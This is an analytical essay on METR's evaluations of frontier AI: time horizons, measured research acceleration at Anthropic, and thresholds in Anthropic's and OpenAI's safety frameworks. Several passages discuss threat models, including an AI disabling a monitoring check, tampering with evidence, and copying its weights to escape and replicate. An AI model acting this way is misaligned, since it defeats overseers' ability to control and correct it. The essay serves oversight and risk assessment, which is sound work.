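METR's argument about AI research concerned an AI that makes researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI. If checking and correcting an agent's code takes a tenth of the time a programmer would have needed to write it, even an agent that writes instantly can make the programmer at most ten times as fast. A larger speed-up therefore requires agents whose work needs very little checking. METR expected the 80 percent horizon to stay about four times shorter than the 50 percent one, so agents would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks.

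METR also had evidence that its tests overstated agents' abilities, since an agent could complete a long task by METR's usual measure and still do it badly. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reports that when an agent tried a small set of the trial's tasks on its own, its code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

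This is a good argument against a tenfold speed-up from the agents of early 2026. It doesn't rule out a twofold speed-up, which needs much less automation and could still leave a company with too little time to check each model before the next one.

METR argued that "rogue replication" would require an AI to be very reliable at much more complex operations, because police and fraud investigators would be looking for it. That seems right for a single AI with one chance to escape, but less convincing for thousands of attempts when most failures have no consequences. METR did not give a success rate that would count as dangerous.

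METR assessed whether GPT-5 could sabotage an AI company, but left the general question of sabotage out of its next report. It had found it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and thought a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the developer.

Horizons are a particularly poor guide to sabotage because a harmful action can be short. Disabling one check in a monitoring program might take an engineer ten minutes. On the curve above, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would complete about 91 percent of ten-minute tasks, so a lack of skill would rarely stop it. When METR considered whether the model might tamper with evidence, it relied partly on OpenAI's statement that the company didn't use the model for critical safety work or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR hadn't verified this, but such limits on access are a better reason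 for confidence than a short horizon.

Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

### Models beyond 20 hours

Time horizons came close to METR's limit in early 2026. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, twice the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 two months earlier. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours, above METR's worst-case projection of 13 hours 25 minutes. METR had based that projection on OpenAI's models alone, so Anthropic's result doesn't refute it. But a projection for one company's models offers little reassurance if a competitor's models can exceed it.

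When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated suspect runs. If the newest models can do tasks that take a person a work week, as The Information reported, their horizons are about twice METR's limit. The 2025 argument can't establish that these models are safe, but nobody has shown that longer horizons alone make them dangerous.

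METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes a broader assessment that examines a company's internal incidents, whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, far too few to estimate a time horizon of the usual kind. But a task like the NanoGPT speedrun can show whether an agent keeps improving when it has more time and money.

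### Self-replication one step at a time

AISI has used simplified tasks to test the skills an AI would need to copy itself and keep running, such as obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), getting money for computers and installing a copy on them. The best models' success rate on these tasks rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in the two years to 2025. AISI cautioned that an AI would be unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where it would have to carry out several steps in a row without being noticed.

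Suppose replication takes five such steps and the agent gets one try at each. At a 5 percent success rate per step, the chain succeeds about once in 3.2 million attempts. At 60 percent, it succeeds about once in 13. A twelvefold rise in the success rate per step makes the chain about 250,000 times as likely to succeed.

These figures are based on the assumption that every step is equally hard. Failures may instead cluster on particular steps, as they do on METR's tasks, and a chain will always fail if it includes a step the agent never completes. AISI's tests would reveal this only if they included that step in a realistic form.

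An AI that escapes can establish a growing population only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down. If one attempt in 13 succeeds, a copy has to survive for more than 13 attempts. That means about two weeks if an attempt takes a day, but only a little over half a day if it takes an hour. A success rate on component skills measures neither how long an attempt takes nor how long a copy survives.

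### From a checkpoint to a doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. From October 2024, it included a checkpoint for models that could independently do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching this checkpoint would lead to further testing, but not automatically to stronger protection.

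Whether a model has reached such a checkpoint depends on the success rate required. METR's curve puts Claude Opus 4.5's success rate at about 62 percent on two-hour tasks and 43 percent on eight-hour tasks, so it would reach the checkpoint if the required rate were 40 percent but not if it were 80 percent. The checkpoint would also miss a ten-minute act of sabotage, or an agent that completes a month-long attack once in a hundred tries.

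The current limit is based on a result, which Rodriguez describes as the point where Anthropic's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal. The limit doesn't depend on whether one agent works alone for a month or thousands of agents each save a researcher ten minutes.

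Anthropic published its first Risk Report under version 3 of the policy in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report drew on internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of model use. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

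Events supported that last objection. Later in the year, Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training. An evaluator waiting for an agent that could do all the research alone would have missed the speedup.

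### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results of the review that Anthropic invited. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

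METR estimates that Anthropic has improved its models 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't account for every choice in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

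METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two reasons why the estimate might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress during METR's comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 25 percent faster than in that period, an estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. An index of easily checked tasks can also rise quickly while agents still do long, poorly defined research badly.

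Much of the evidence comes from models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. METR's estimate includes newer internal models, so it is higher than the earlier estimate of 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and that the pace didn't change lastingly. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell when Anthropic crosses its limit.

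In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Taken literally, that would exceed the tenfold speed-up that METR had treated in 2025 as a precursor of catastrophe. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and its own trial had shown that programmers can believe AI is helping when it is slowing them down.

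The polls could be accurate even though the company's pace only doubled. If half of the work that determines the pace became 12 times as fast and the other half stayed the same, the work overall would go about 1.8 times as fast. Waiting for experiments could account for some of the half that didn't speed up.

### Has Anthropic crossed its line?

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the line. Both can be true because Anthropic's line, a doubling of the pace of research, is an early warning. The danger comes from what later models can do and how little time people have to prepare for them, rather than from the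 faster research itself.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read the November findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this limit. If only the acceleration due to AI counts, the central estimates leave some doubt. If METR's figure of 80 percent for AI's share refers to the additional speed, AI raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, and other causes added the remaining 0.2. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the earlier level, which is well within METR's interval.

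| Total pace | Pace with only AI's share of the acceleration |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
| 2.8 times | 2.4 times |

METR called the 80 percent figure substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic is arguably close enough to its threshold to act as if it had crossed it. Waiting for a clear answer would be risky, since METR's estimate required a year of data and the company made about two years of progress in that time. METR saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the review.

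Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

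His second reason is serious because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. But it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from everyone. thezvi suggests that Congress should obtain the full report, which would allow further scrutiny without giving competitors the details.

Even a perfect measure of Anthropic's pace of research would miss some dangerous agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to speed up anyone's research, and a company that falls behind in research could still have a model capable of such an attack.

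### What OpenAI's Critical level requires

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. One is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

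This definition covers what a model can achieve, so a ten-minute attack can count as much as one that would take a person a month. It doesn't state how often the model has to succeed. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, evaluators who make ten attempts per target will see no success on a given target about 90 percent of the time. With 300 independent attempts, they would see at least one success about 95 percent of the time. This difference matters because an attacker with enough money could make many attempts. The reliability of a finding that a model is below Critical therefore depends on how many attempts the evaluators made and how varied they were.

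OpenAI sets separate limits for AI that improves AI, and says GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below even the High level. In the April 2025 framework, one way to reach the Critical level was for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. A company that doubled its pace, as Anthropic may have done, would be well short of this fivefold speedup.

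The cybersecurity level would also exclude attacks on easier targets. Many hospitals and small companies run networks that are much less secure than the systems in OpenAI's definition, and an agent may be able to break into thousands of them with known methods. A dangerous system can also fall below the level because humans help it. The GTG-1002 hackers made a few decisions themselves, so their attacks wouldn't have met a standard that requires the model to act without human help.
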